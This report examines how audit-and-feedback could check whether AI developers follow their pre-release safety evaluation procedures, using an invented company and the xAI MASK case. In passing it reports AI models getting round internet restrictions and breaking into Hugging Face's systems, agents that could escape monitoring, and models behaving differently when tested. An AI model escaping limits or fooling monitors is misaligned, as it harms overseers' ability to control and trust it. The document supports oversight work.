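# Audit, Feedback and Public Reporting to Keep AI Developers to Their Safety Evaluation Procedures

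## What audit and feedback is, and which evaluation procedures it would check

Audit and feedback is a method of bringing professional practice closer to a stated standard. Someone measures what practitioners do, compares it with the standard, reports the result to them, and later measures again. The method developed in medicine, where researchers have tested it on doctors and other health professionals in hundreds of randomised trials. *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) reports an average increase of 6.2 percentage points in the desired practice.

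AI developers have a similar gap. The companies that build the most capable models have published promises to test them for dangerous abilities before release, but outsiders find that the companies keep these promises unevenly. Under audit and feedback, auditors would compare what a company did with what it promised, tell the company what they found, and check again later.

### What developers have promised

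A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer runs on a model before letting people outside the company use it. Some evaluations look for dangerous abilities, such as whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Others test the safeguards, the trained refusals and filters that should stop users from reaching those abilities. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that testers usually send the model harmful requests and note whether it refuses, offers something safer or complies. Red-teamers, whose job is to attack the system, then try to get round the refusals with role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questioning. Most of this testing still happens inside the companies.

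Developers describe their evaluation procedures in safety frameworks, which are published policies that set risk thresholds, the tests for them, and what the developer will do if a model crosses one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model crosses the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

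METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks address when or how often to evaluate, but only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. An auditor cannot hold a company to a step it never promised, so the other five frameworks contain nothing about thoroughness to check.

After testing a model, the developer publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card) that reports the tests and safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, describes this as common practice. The card is the developer's own account of how it kept its promises, so an auditor would also want the records behind it.

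Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments hosted. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists ten from North America (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), five from Asia and the Middle East (G42, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) and one from Europe, Mistral AI. The text of their Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is voluntary and goes well beyond publishing a document. The signatories said that they would:

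- assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them;
- set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy it at all if they cannot keep the risk below that level;
- assign roles and resources for keeping to all this, and be open with the public about how they carry it out, except where openness would add to the risk or give away sensitive commercial information.

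Two further clauses are relevant to auditing. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which commits them to defining thresholds precisely. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether they follow their frameworks, so a company could meet this commitment by stating that outsiders have no part.

By December 2025, ten of the sixteen had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, listed Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as signatories without one. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

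### Where the method came from and how a round works

Ivers and Foy trace clinical audit back to Florence Nightingale, whose records from the Crimean War showed the death rate among British soldiers falling from 40% to 2%. Half a century later Ernest Codman, an American surgeon, followed up his own patients and published the results, including errors of judgement and technique. In 1956 Paul Lembcke, a US epidemiologist, described an audit close to the modern form. He reported that surgeons in one hospital performed fewer major pelvic operations that reviewers judged unjustified after receiving data comparing their operations. In Britain audit became national policy only after a run of scandals in the 1990s, including one over the children's heart surgery programme at Bristol Royal Infirmary.

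For an AI developer, a round would go like this:

1. **Choose a standard.** The auditors take the developer's evaluation procedure, that is, the steps it has said it will take to test a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release. They break it into audit criteria, each a single statement that they can mark met, partly met or not met on stated evidence.
2. **Measure.** For one particular release they gather test logs, dates and reports, and mark every criterion.
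3. **Feed back.** They take the findings to the people responsible for the procedure, who can dispute them or accept them.
4. **Correct.** The developer answers each finding with a corrective action, a specific change with a named owner and a deadline.
5. **Measure again.** A re-audit on the same criteria shows whether the developer made the corrections and whether they have lasted.

The first step is complicated because the standard changes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Auditors therefore have to identify the version that applied on the day of release. They also have to distinguish decay, in which staff follow an unchanged procedure less and less over time, from a weakened commitment, in which the company rewrites the procedure to require less. When a commitment is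 weakened, compliance can look steady while the safety work shrinks.

Ivers and Foy name two assumptions behind using audit and feedback to change behaviour. The first is that someone can measure the relevant practice accurately and quickly, and the second is that professionals who learn of a gap between what they do and what they should do will want to close it. Control theory, which underlies the method, describes a loop in which a motivated person notices a discrepancy and acts to reduce it. Repeated reports of the same gap should be harder to ignore than a single report, though the trial results on repetition are less clear-cut than the theory.

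Both assumptions look weaker for AI developers than for doctors. The companies hold the records needed for accurate measurement. And doctors who prescribe badly often do not know it, whereas a company that releases a model before finishing its tests may have knowingly put the launch date first, in which case it would learn nothing new from feedback. Feedback might still work on staff who argued unsuccessfully for finishing the tests, or on a board that never heard about the problem, but not through the mechanism described in the clinical theory.

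### Inspection, certification and testing the model

Inspection, a close relative of audit and feedback, usually means that a public authority enters a site with legal powers and can penalise what it finds. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites onsite examination in nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing. An auditor in the clinical tradition may look at much the same evidence but aims to help the professionals improve, and Ivers and Foy stress that the method relies on implicit motives instead of explicit rewards and punishments.

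In practice, audit and feedback can overlap with public reporting. Germany runs a mandatory audit of hospitals in 30 areas of acute care, sends each hospital a comparison with the national average, and publishes many of the indicators. Reporting AI audit results under each developer's name would be similarly public. Public reporting adds outside pressure and may also make staff more guarded with the auditors.

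Certification is meant for a different audience from audit and feedback. A certifier checks an organisation against a standard and issues a certificate that customers or regulators can rely on, so what matters is whether the organisation passed. Audit and feedback involves no certificate, and is useful for identifying particular shortfalls and checking what has happened to them by the next round.

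Testing the model is the easiest of the three to confuse with a compliance audit, because both involve outsiders and dangerous abilities. An outside evaluator tests what the model can do, while a compliance auditor checks whether the developer followed its own procedure. Similarly, examining a patient is different from checking whether the doctor ordered the right blood test.

A developer can skip half its procedure and still release a harmless model, or follow a poor procedure exactly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' framework documents, gives the Emirati company G42 only 25% for internal audit, partly because G42 promises to verify compliance with its policy, which is different from checking whether its controls work.

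This limit is more serious for AI than for medicine. Ivers and Foy quote an old distinction: research discovers the right thing to do, while audit "is intended to make sure that the thing is done right". Clinical auditors usually take their standard from guidelines backed by a body of research, whereas AI developers mostly write their own evaluation procedures, and the science behind them is young. Bengio and colleagues note that benchmarks vary greatly in quality and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. A perfect audit result would show that a company did what it said, but not whether its tests could have caught a dangerous model.

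### Four questions inside "compliance"

Judging whether a developer complied with an evaluation procedure involves at least four separate questions: did it run the test, did it do so before release, did it run the test as specified, and did it report the result? A developer can do some of these and not others.

Suppose a company called Norland has a safety framework that requires three tests before any release. Norland must test whether the final version of the model can help with biological weapons, test its cyberattack ability with software tools and ten attempts at each task, and have an outside team attack the safeguards for two weeks. It must also publish all the results in the system card on the day of release. Norland launches its model on 14 May. The auditors later find the following.

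| Test | Done? | Before release? | As specified? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Met | Met: finished 2 May | Not met: staff tested an earlier version of the model | Partly met: in the card, with no mention of the earlier version |
| Cyberattack | Met | Met: finished 9 May | Met: tools and ten attempts | Not met: absent from the card |
| Outside attack on safeguards | Met | Not met: ran from 11 to 25 May | Met: the full two weeks | Partly met: in an addendum in June |

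Norland can truthfully say that it carried out all three tests in its framework, even though none went as promised. Anyone who has only the system card on launch day knows less than Norland or its critics, because the card reports only the test with the faulty method and omits the one that Norland ran properly. Outsiders cannot tell whether an unreported test was run.

The findings also need different fixes. The biology finding needs a new test on the released version, the cyber finding needs a paragraph in the card, and the late attack on the safeguards needs a change to the launch schedule. A single compliance score, such as seven of the twelve cells met, would hide these differences.

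Auditors need to define "before release", because companies often release models in stages, first to selected customers and then to everyone, and use them internally before either. Harm can occur during that internal use. Charnock and colleagues describe how OpenAI models, during internal testing in 2026, got round restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Auditors who count only from the public launch would mark a procedure as met even though the risky period began weeks earlier. METR reports that frameworks typically call for evaluations during training and after deployment as well as before it, so auditors can check some of the earlier period where a developer has promised those evaluations.

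*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, has separate categories for the scope of evaluation, its trigger and threshold, its method, and the disclosure of results, which correspond roughly to the four questions. Two of its other categories also concern evaluation. One is third-party involvement, which is part of the specification in Norland's case. The other is the action a developer must take after a given result. This is separate from testing and reporting, since a company can do both correctly and then release a model that its own framework required it to hold back.

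### How much outside checking exists

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that outside assessments of developers' compliance with their safety frameworks "remain limited" because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and there are no standardised external audits.

Outsiders have gained more access since then. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues describe both visits and call for continuous assessments of this kind, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that by November OpenAI had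 signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). This is close to a compliance audit, but it examines the quality of the tests. As ITPro describes the agreements, none of the four firms has been assigned to check whether OpenAI followed its published procedure for a given release.

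Under Illinois' SB 315, large developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's requirements, which include publishing a framework. California's SB 53 leaves companies to design and disclose their own practices and assigns government bodies to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls California's approach a first step.

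None of this is evidence that audit and feedback would work on AI developers. No trial of audit and feedback on AI developers appears to have been published as of November 2026, and the nearest literature consists of proposals and pilots like those above. Cochrane, the organisation behind the standard reviews of medical evidence, collected 292 trials for its 2025 review, *Audit and feedback effects on professional practice*. All of them studied health professionals, and in 81% the recipients were physicians, according to the review's abstract.

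A randomised trial would be hard to run. One English study that Ivers and Foy describe randomised 144 general practices, while METR found only twelve developers with a framework. Doctors also write prescriptions every day, but a developer releases only a handful of major models a year, so each round of measurement would rest on very few events. A few willing companies could still manage repeated measurement on fixed criteria, starting some releases before the first feedback to provide a baseline.

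## Writing criteria that can be checked

Repeated measurement needs criteria that two auditors would interpret the same way. Developers have worded few of their promises that precisely, so auditors must first rewrite the rest.

When a commitment is vague, whoever scores it has to decide what counts as meeting it. One of the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024 mentions "empowering trust and safety teams". In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) passed a company on this point if its public documents identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Another reasonable scorer might have required the team to have a veto over launches and passed different companies.

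Promises about testing are easier to pin down, though they usually bundle several things together. Take Norland, the invented company whose framework requires an outside team to attack the safeguards for two weeks before any release. The auditors would have to settle:

- who counts as outside, and whether that includes a firm that also sells Norland its test software;
- which version of the model the team must attack;
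- whether the two weeks must end before the public launch or before the first customer gets access;
- which records would prove it, such as the contract, the access logs and the team's own report;
- what earns a "partly met", for example ten days out of fourteen.

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show completion. Until developers do this, auditors should write down their interpretation of each commitment and show it to the developer before anyone opens the logs. Otherwise the interpretation will tend to shift to fit what the logs contain.

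Auditors sometimes also have to choose which document to take the criteria from. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes how Anthropic published a second, thinner framework to satisfy California's SB 53 just before the law took effect, while keeping its more detailed voluntary policy. She expects that an auditor using the thinner document would probably find Anthropic compliant. It seems better to use the most demanding text that the developer still presents as its policy.

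### Three published instruments

Three published instruments come close to what an auditor needs, but none scores how well a developer followed its own procedure for a particular release.

Wang and colleagues scored companies' practices, as far as the companies disclose them. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, kept the original wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. They modelled the method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scoring of developers' openness. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The mean was 53%.

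*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, scores twelve companies only on what they have promised in their frameworks. Its 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the companies did not write the standard. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 54%.

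*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard with 28 criteria for how a system card should describe a benchmark test of chemical or biological ability. The criteria cover the threat that motivates the test, its design and grading, how hard staff tried to draw out the model's abilities, the results, the human or other baseline, and the conclusions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025.

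| | Wang and colleagues | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Disclosed practice | Written promises | Reporting of tests |
| Criteria | 30 | 65 | 28 |
| Marks | Yes or no | Seven steps, from 0 to 100% | 1, 0.5 or 0 |
| Silence | Scores 0 | Scores 0 | Scores 0, unless an independent body vouches for the missing details |
| Disagreement | Two people score everything separately, then all four discuss the disputes | One person scores, two others review | Five people try out a draft, and the designers clarify the wording |

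### The choices behind a score

**Promises and practice.** OpenAI scores 83% on one instrument and 33% on another, and both scores can be right because they measure different things. The first means that OpenAI had published something relevant to most of a list of loosely worded commitments, and the second means that its written promises fall well short of what aviation would expect. The SaferAI researchers put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the AI Safety Index, which also counts research and system cards, ranks Google DeepMind higher. The SaferAI researchers concede that their method may overrate a company with detailed promises and poor follow-through. A compliance audit assesses both the promises and the follow-through.

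**Yes/no or graded marks.** Wang and colleagues chose yes/no marks so that scorers wouldn't struggle over degrees, and admit that this loses information. The seven-step scale keeps the information but creates borderline cases, since it gives 25% to a criterion that a framework has "partially addressed" and 50% to one it has "moderately addressed". McCaslin and colleagues' solution is the most usable for auditors because it defines in advance what earns half a mark and what earns a full one. For test size, a report gets half credit for stating how many questions the model answered. If staff used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original and how they picked the questions.

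A list of criteria gives weights to topics even if it counts every item equally. Seven of the 30 White House indicators concern public reporting, three concern red-teaming and two concern rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Reporting therefore counts more than twice as much as red-teaming, though nobody decided that it was twice as important. The SaferAI researchers assign weights openly, using their own judgement of importance, and give each of their four groups of criteria a quarter of the score.

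Wang and colleagues gave a company 0 both when its documents fell short and when they found no documents. They defend this by saying that companies control their own scores through what they choose to publish. But only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, and silence is reasonable for some of the others. The mean score for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) was 17%. Eleven companies scored 0, and some of them may have kept their security arrangements private. Their results section gives the mean as 22.9%, but it could not exceed 21% with eleven companies on 0, three on two-thirds and none on full marks.

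An auditor with inside access can distinguish "not met" from "no evidence" and should publish the number of each. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues let a developer show them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, which then confirms in the system card that it has seen them.

**Criteria that do not apply.** The White House scores also show that an inapplicable criterion can raise or lower a score when there is no rule for handling it. Eight of the sixteen companies made no audio or image models, and most companies in that position got full marks for watermarking such content. But companies that largely do not develop models could get 0 for failing to describe how they protect model weights. The reporting standard avoids this problem by having separate questions for tests that humans grade and tests that software grades, and for tests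 with and without a human baseline. As a result, 22 or 23 of the 28 criteria apply to a typical test.

Two members of Wang's team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 75.6%. The team calls this agreement substantial. But if each scorer marked about half the indicators as met, as the final scores suggest, they would have agreed about half the time by chance, so agreement beyond chance was more modest. The team attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. In the SaferAI study, reviewers started from a colleague's existing score, which is quicker, but people who see a score first are more likely to accept it.

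For a compliance audit, having two auditors mark every criterion separately seems worth the extra work. They would take their disagreements to a third auditor and keep the original marks on file. A criterion that the two often marked differently needs rewriting before the next release.

### Ten criteria for one release

Suppose Norland releases a second model on 3 November, in a standard and a fast variant. The auditors draw ten criteria from Norland's framework and find the following.

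| Criterion | Finding | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff finished the biology and cyberattack tests before any customer had access | Finished on 28 October | Met |
| 2. Staff tested the version that customers received | File records match | Met |
| 3. The tests covered every variant on sale | Fast variant had only the biology test | Partly met |
| 4. The cyberattack test used software tools and ten attempts per task | Tools, but four attempts | Partly met |
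| 5. The biology test used a copy of the model without its trained refusals | Confirmed in the logs | Met |
| 6. Norland fixed its thresholds in writing before seeing results | Dated in September | Met |
| 7. A named executive compared each result with its threshold and signed before launch | Signed on 31 October | Met |
| 8. An outside team attacked the safeguards for two weeks before launch | No outside team | Not met |
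| 9. The system card came out on launch day | Eleven days late | Not met |
| 10. The card reports every test that Norland ran | All there | Met |

Norland meets six of the ten criteria, partly meets two and does not meet two. It scores 60% under strict scoring, where only "met" counts, and 70% with half credit for "partly met".

Norland objects to criterion 8, arguing that the new model is only a modest update, so an outside attack would have added nothing. If the auditors agree and rule the criterion out of scope, the strict score rises to 6 out of 9, or 67%, and the score with half credit to 78%, even though Norland has done no extra testing. The auditors should reject the objection, because the framework requires the outside attack before any release.

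Weighting the criteria also changes the score. If the auditors count criteria 4, 7 and 8 twice because they think drawing out abilities, basing decisions on the threshold and outside testing do most to prevent harm, the strict score falls to 54%. Depending on the scoring rules, the same evidence can therefore give a score from 54% to 78%. A developer could also appear to improve from 60% to 70% between two audits only because the auditors had started giving half credit. The auditors need to set the scoring rules before the first audit, keep them for the re-audit, and publish the marks for all ten criteria beside any percentage.

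### Vague wording and rewarded paperwork

Some sentences in frameworks are hard to turn into criteria. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, as Gallagher recounts, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. Most people would call the increase in score material, but the framework gives no number for an auditor to check it against. A usable criterion would name a benchmark and the size of the increase that requires new evaluations.

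OpenAI had a similar dispute that month over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher read OpenAI's framework as requiring that class to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. Nobody was responsible for settling the question before launch. An audit could at least record the disputed clause and the reading that both sides will use next time.

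Other sentences commit the company to nothing. If a framework says the company "may consider" a pause, the company complies whether or not it pauses. The SaferAI researchers give such language a lower score, but a compliance auditor cannot score it and would do better to publish a list of the sentences that contain no checkable criterion. The list would also deter companies from protecting their scores by filling their frameworks with "may".

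Some criteria have the opposite problem of being easy to check but capturing little. A reviewer can verify in a minute that Norland has a policy on drawing out a model's abilities, but needs a day in the logs to count the attempts per task. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, although its end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. To treat all sixteen companies alike, they credited constructive steps even where a company did contradictory things elsewhere.

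McCaslin and colleagues dropped items of unclear value to outside readers from their standard and replaced vague questions with concrete ones. For example, they ask about the question-writers' experience in the field and whether anyone independent reviewed the answer key, rather than whether the report describes how designers developed the test. They acknowledge that a report can meet the whole standard while describing badly flawed tests, because they judge only whether readers could spot the flaws.

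*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results from AI benchmarks of every kind, and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outsider had reported on the same test, the developer had filled in none of these settings and the outsider had filled in 16.6%. Reporting criteria are therefore worth having, but each needs to be paired with one that checks what staff did. In the Norland table, criterion 10 covers the card, and criteria 2 to 5 cover the tests behind it.

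### The xAI case

Scope exceptions do the most damage because they remove a failure from the score altogether. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, released a model that had failed to meet one of the company's own limits.

xAI (2025) last updated its Risk Management Framework on 20 August that year. The document is loose in many places but contains two firm limits on deployment. One caps how often a model may answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and the other requires "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a benchmark that asks a model for its view neutrally and again under pressure to lie, and measures how often the model contradicts what it believes. As raw material for a criterion this is excellent, since it names the test, the number and the decision that depends on it.

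Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) for a model designed for programming. The card reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI had run the same evaluation on the final version of the model as it had for its earlier Grok 4, and released the model anyway.

According to Gallagher, xAI justified this by arguing that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. In its own card, xAI neither mentions the threshold nor claims an exemption from it. Instead, xAI makes a judgement about risk, writing that it intended the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". The card also weakens the argument, because xAI acknowledges in it that people can use the model for general chat, and says it ran most of the Grok 4 evaluations on the model for that reason.

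The framework does not exempt coding models either. The closest it comes is a closing passage where xAI says the expected benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies, such as giving a model with dangerous hacking ability to trusted defenders. xAI might have tried to stretch that passage to cover a coding assistant available through its business service and outside partners, but the card does not cite it.

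On this public evidence, an auditor with five criteria would give xAI 60%. xAI would pass for running the test, using the right version and publishing the result. It would fail for breaching the limit and for not recording which exception it relied on and who approved it. If the auditor ruled the limit out of scope, there would be no breach to explain, so both failures would disappear and xAI would score 100%. A rubric that covered only reporting would also have given xAI a high score, which is partly fair, since outsiders know about the breach only because xAI published the number.

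The coding argument has some merit. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, though critical of xAI, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, which would make exceeding the limit weak evidence of danger. Gallagher replies in effect that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. An auditor does not need to settle this. If xAI thinks the limit suits only chat models, it can write that into the framework, with reasons, before the next release. An exception that a company first argues for after seeing the score should count as a breach.

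The case also shows why Norland's criteria on timing and variants are necessary. xAI's launch announcement disclosed that the company had quietly released the model a week earlier under the codename "sonic" and had then deployed several new versions in response to feedback. Outsiders had access before the official launch, which is why Norland's first criterion counts from customer access. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for another xAI model, lists a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it does not. The model therefore meets the limit only when it reasons, and the framework does not specify which setting counts.

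The test has since changed. xAI's framework for California's law, dated 30 December 2025, kept the limit of 1 in 2, still with no exception for coding models (xAI, 2025). By April 2026, xAI was measuring dishonesty on a modified version of MASK (*Grok 4.20 Model Card*, 2026). The modified test may be harder or easier, and the limit's wording does not reflect the change. To compare a 2026 score with the 2025 limit, an auditor would need xAI to run the same model on both versions.

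## Choosing the auditor and securing access

Most audit criteria depend on the developer's cooperation. For example, no outsider can make xAI run one model on two versions of a test. Choosing an auditor therefore largely means settling how much the developer will let that auditor see. The candidates are outsiders who score public documents, reviewers under contract, evaluators who work inside the company, and government institutes. A developer's internal audit department can also do some of the checking, but the public has less reason to trust it.

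### What each could find out

Outsiders with only public documents could settle for certain just one of the ten criteria for Norland's November release. They could tell that the system card came out late, but they would learn of the missing attempts and the missing outside attack only if Norland admitted them.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the AI Safety Index, scores developers from the outside. Its *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records which evaluators had access to a model, at what stage, and on what terms. In one entry, evaluators could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work, and the company had written its own summary of their findings. This scoring requires no permission, so it can continue when a developer refuses to cooperate. If a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can also test the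 model without permission. In METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, the evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models are labeled "no company involvement", while those of OpenAI and Anthropic models are partnerships. But the weights do not show which tests the developer ran before release.

Reviewers under contract can get the records. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues expect compliance audits of this kind, which they call reviews, to increase compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also expect reviews to cost money, create security risks and sometimes damage reputations, but think that practices from other industries could reduce these problems. A company has to decide who conducts the review and how, what information the reviewer can use, what to disclose, how the findings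 will affect development and deployment, and when reviews take place. The paper gives a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer to each question, so a reluctant developer could start with the minimalist ones.

A reviewer with Norland's logs, file records, signed decisions and contracts could mark all ten criteria. The least reliable mark would be on whether the card reports every test that Norland ran, because a reviewer who sees only a folder that Norland put together cannot notice a test missing from both the folder and the card. To find it, the reviewer would have to search the system where staff launch tests, or ask the staff.

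Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that external evaluators can test more effectively from inside the company. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before launch. Apollo Research says this is too late to catch harm during internal use, and that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures and controls as on the model. This also supports letting auditors into the company, though Apollo Research is mainly arguing for evaluators who study the model's behaviour.

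Government institutes have access through voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The American centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and found two unknown vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker take control of the computer. An institute does not need a developer's fees, and it could serve as the outside team that Norland's framework requires. It would then know first-hand whether the attack on the safeguards lasted two weeks. But it would not know whether an executive had signed off the results unless its agreement covered records of decisions.

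### How much confidence an audit can support

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels depend on what auditors can see and how much they must take on trust.

| Level | Access | What the findings can support | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | Yes: the peak of current practice |
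| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Conclusions that also take in risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper again, with auditors verifying more claims directly | More confidence that auditors have caught subtle errors | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check the relevant systems and processes without trusting the company | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

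Auditors' access could include a model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the audit's scope and level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest audit level as a baseline for all frontier developers. The scheme is a proposal, and several of its 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which carry out such assessments.

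In a compliance audit, the levels are mainly useful for qualifying the word "met". Suppose Norland exports its test logs and sends them to the auditors, who count ten attempts per task. "Met" then means that the logs Norland supplied show ten attempts. If the auditors pull the logs themselves and compare them with the bills for computing time, "met" is much stronger evidence that Norland made ten attempts per task. Norland could still have faked its records, and according to Brundage and colleagues, no audit can yet rule that out.

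This may be tolerable, because the failures that outsiders have found so far look more like haste, loose wording and exceptions argued after the fact than like forgery. xAI, for example, published the number that put it in breach of its own limit. An audit at the second level would probably catch most such failures. Auditors should print the audit level beside the results, because a reader who sees "10 of 10 met" will otherwise assume the strongest level of audit.

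Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. A finding about one release lasts longer, since the date Norland finished its cyberattack test will not change. But a general conclusion that Norland follows its procedure needs an expiry date.

### The METR and Redwood pilot

The most informative test of access terms so far took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. This review was separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters described the terms in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, published by The Straits Times.

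Each organisation sent one researcher. The two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several previously unknown weaknesses, including ways in which an agent might have escaped monitoring or its security limits.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although evaluators could do so in some earlier work. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

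OpenAI told the assessors that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They had assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. By October, the summary described an older system, and readers had only OpenAI's word for what had changed since.

The pilot included the measurement, feedback and corrective action steps of audit and feedback, but no re-audit. Under OpenAI's terms, two people found real problems in three weeks, which is good evidence that access of this depth is worth having. But the terms gave outsiders no way to confirm the repairs. A return visit would have taken little work, since the evaluators already knew which weaknesses to retest.

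Auditors need enough time with a developer's records as well as access to them, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first allowed the investigators only two of the six days they spent on site. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers. A compliance audit of one release involves far fewer records, but a developer can still prevent a thorough audit by opening all its logs for only two days.

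### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access". OpenAI then set out its priorities in a document summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One priority is independent assessment of safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately. OpenAI wanted assessors to ask whether the evidence holds up and whether the team followed the conditions in the safety case, and the second question amounts to a compliance audit.

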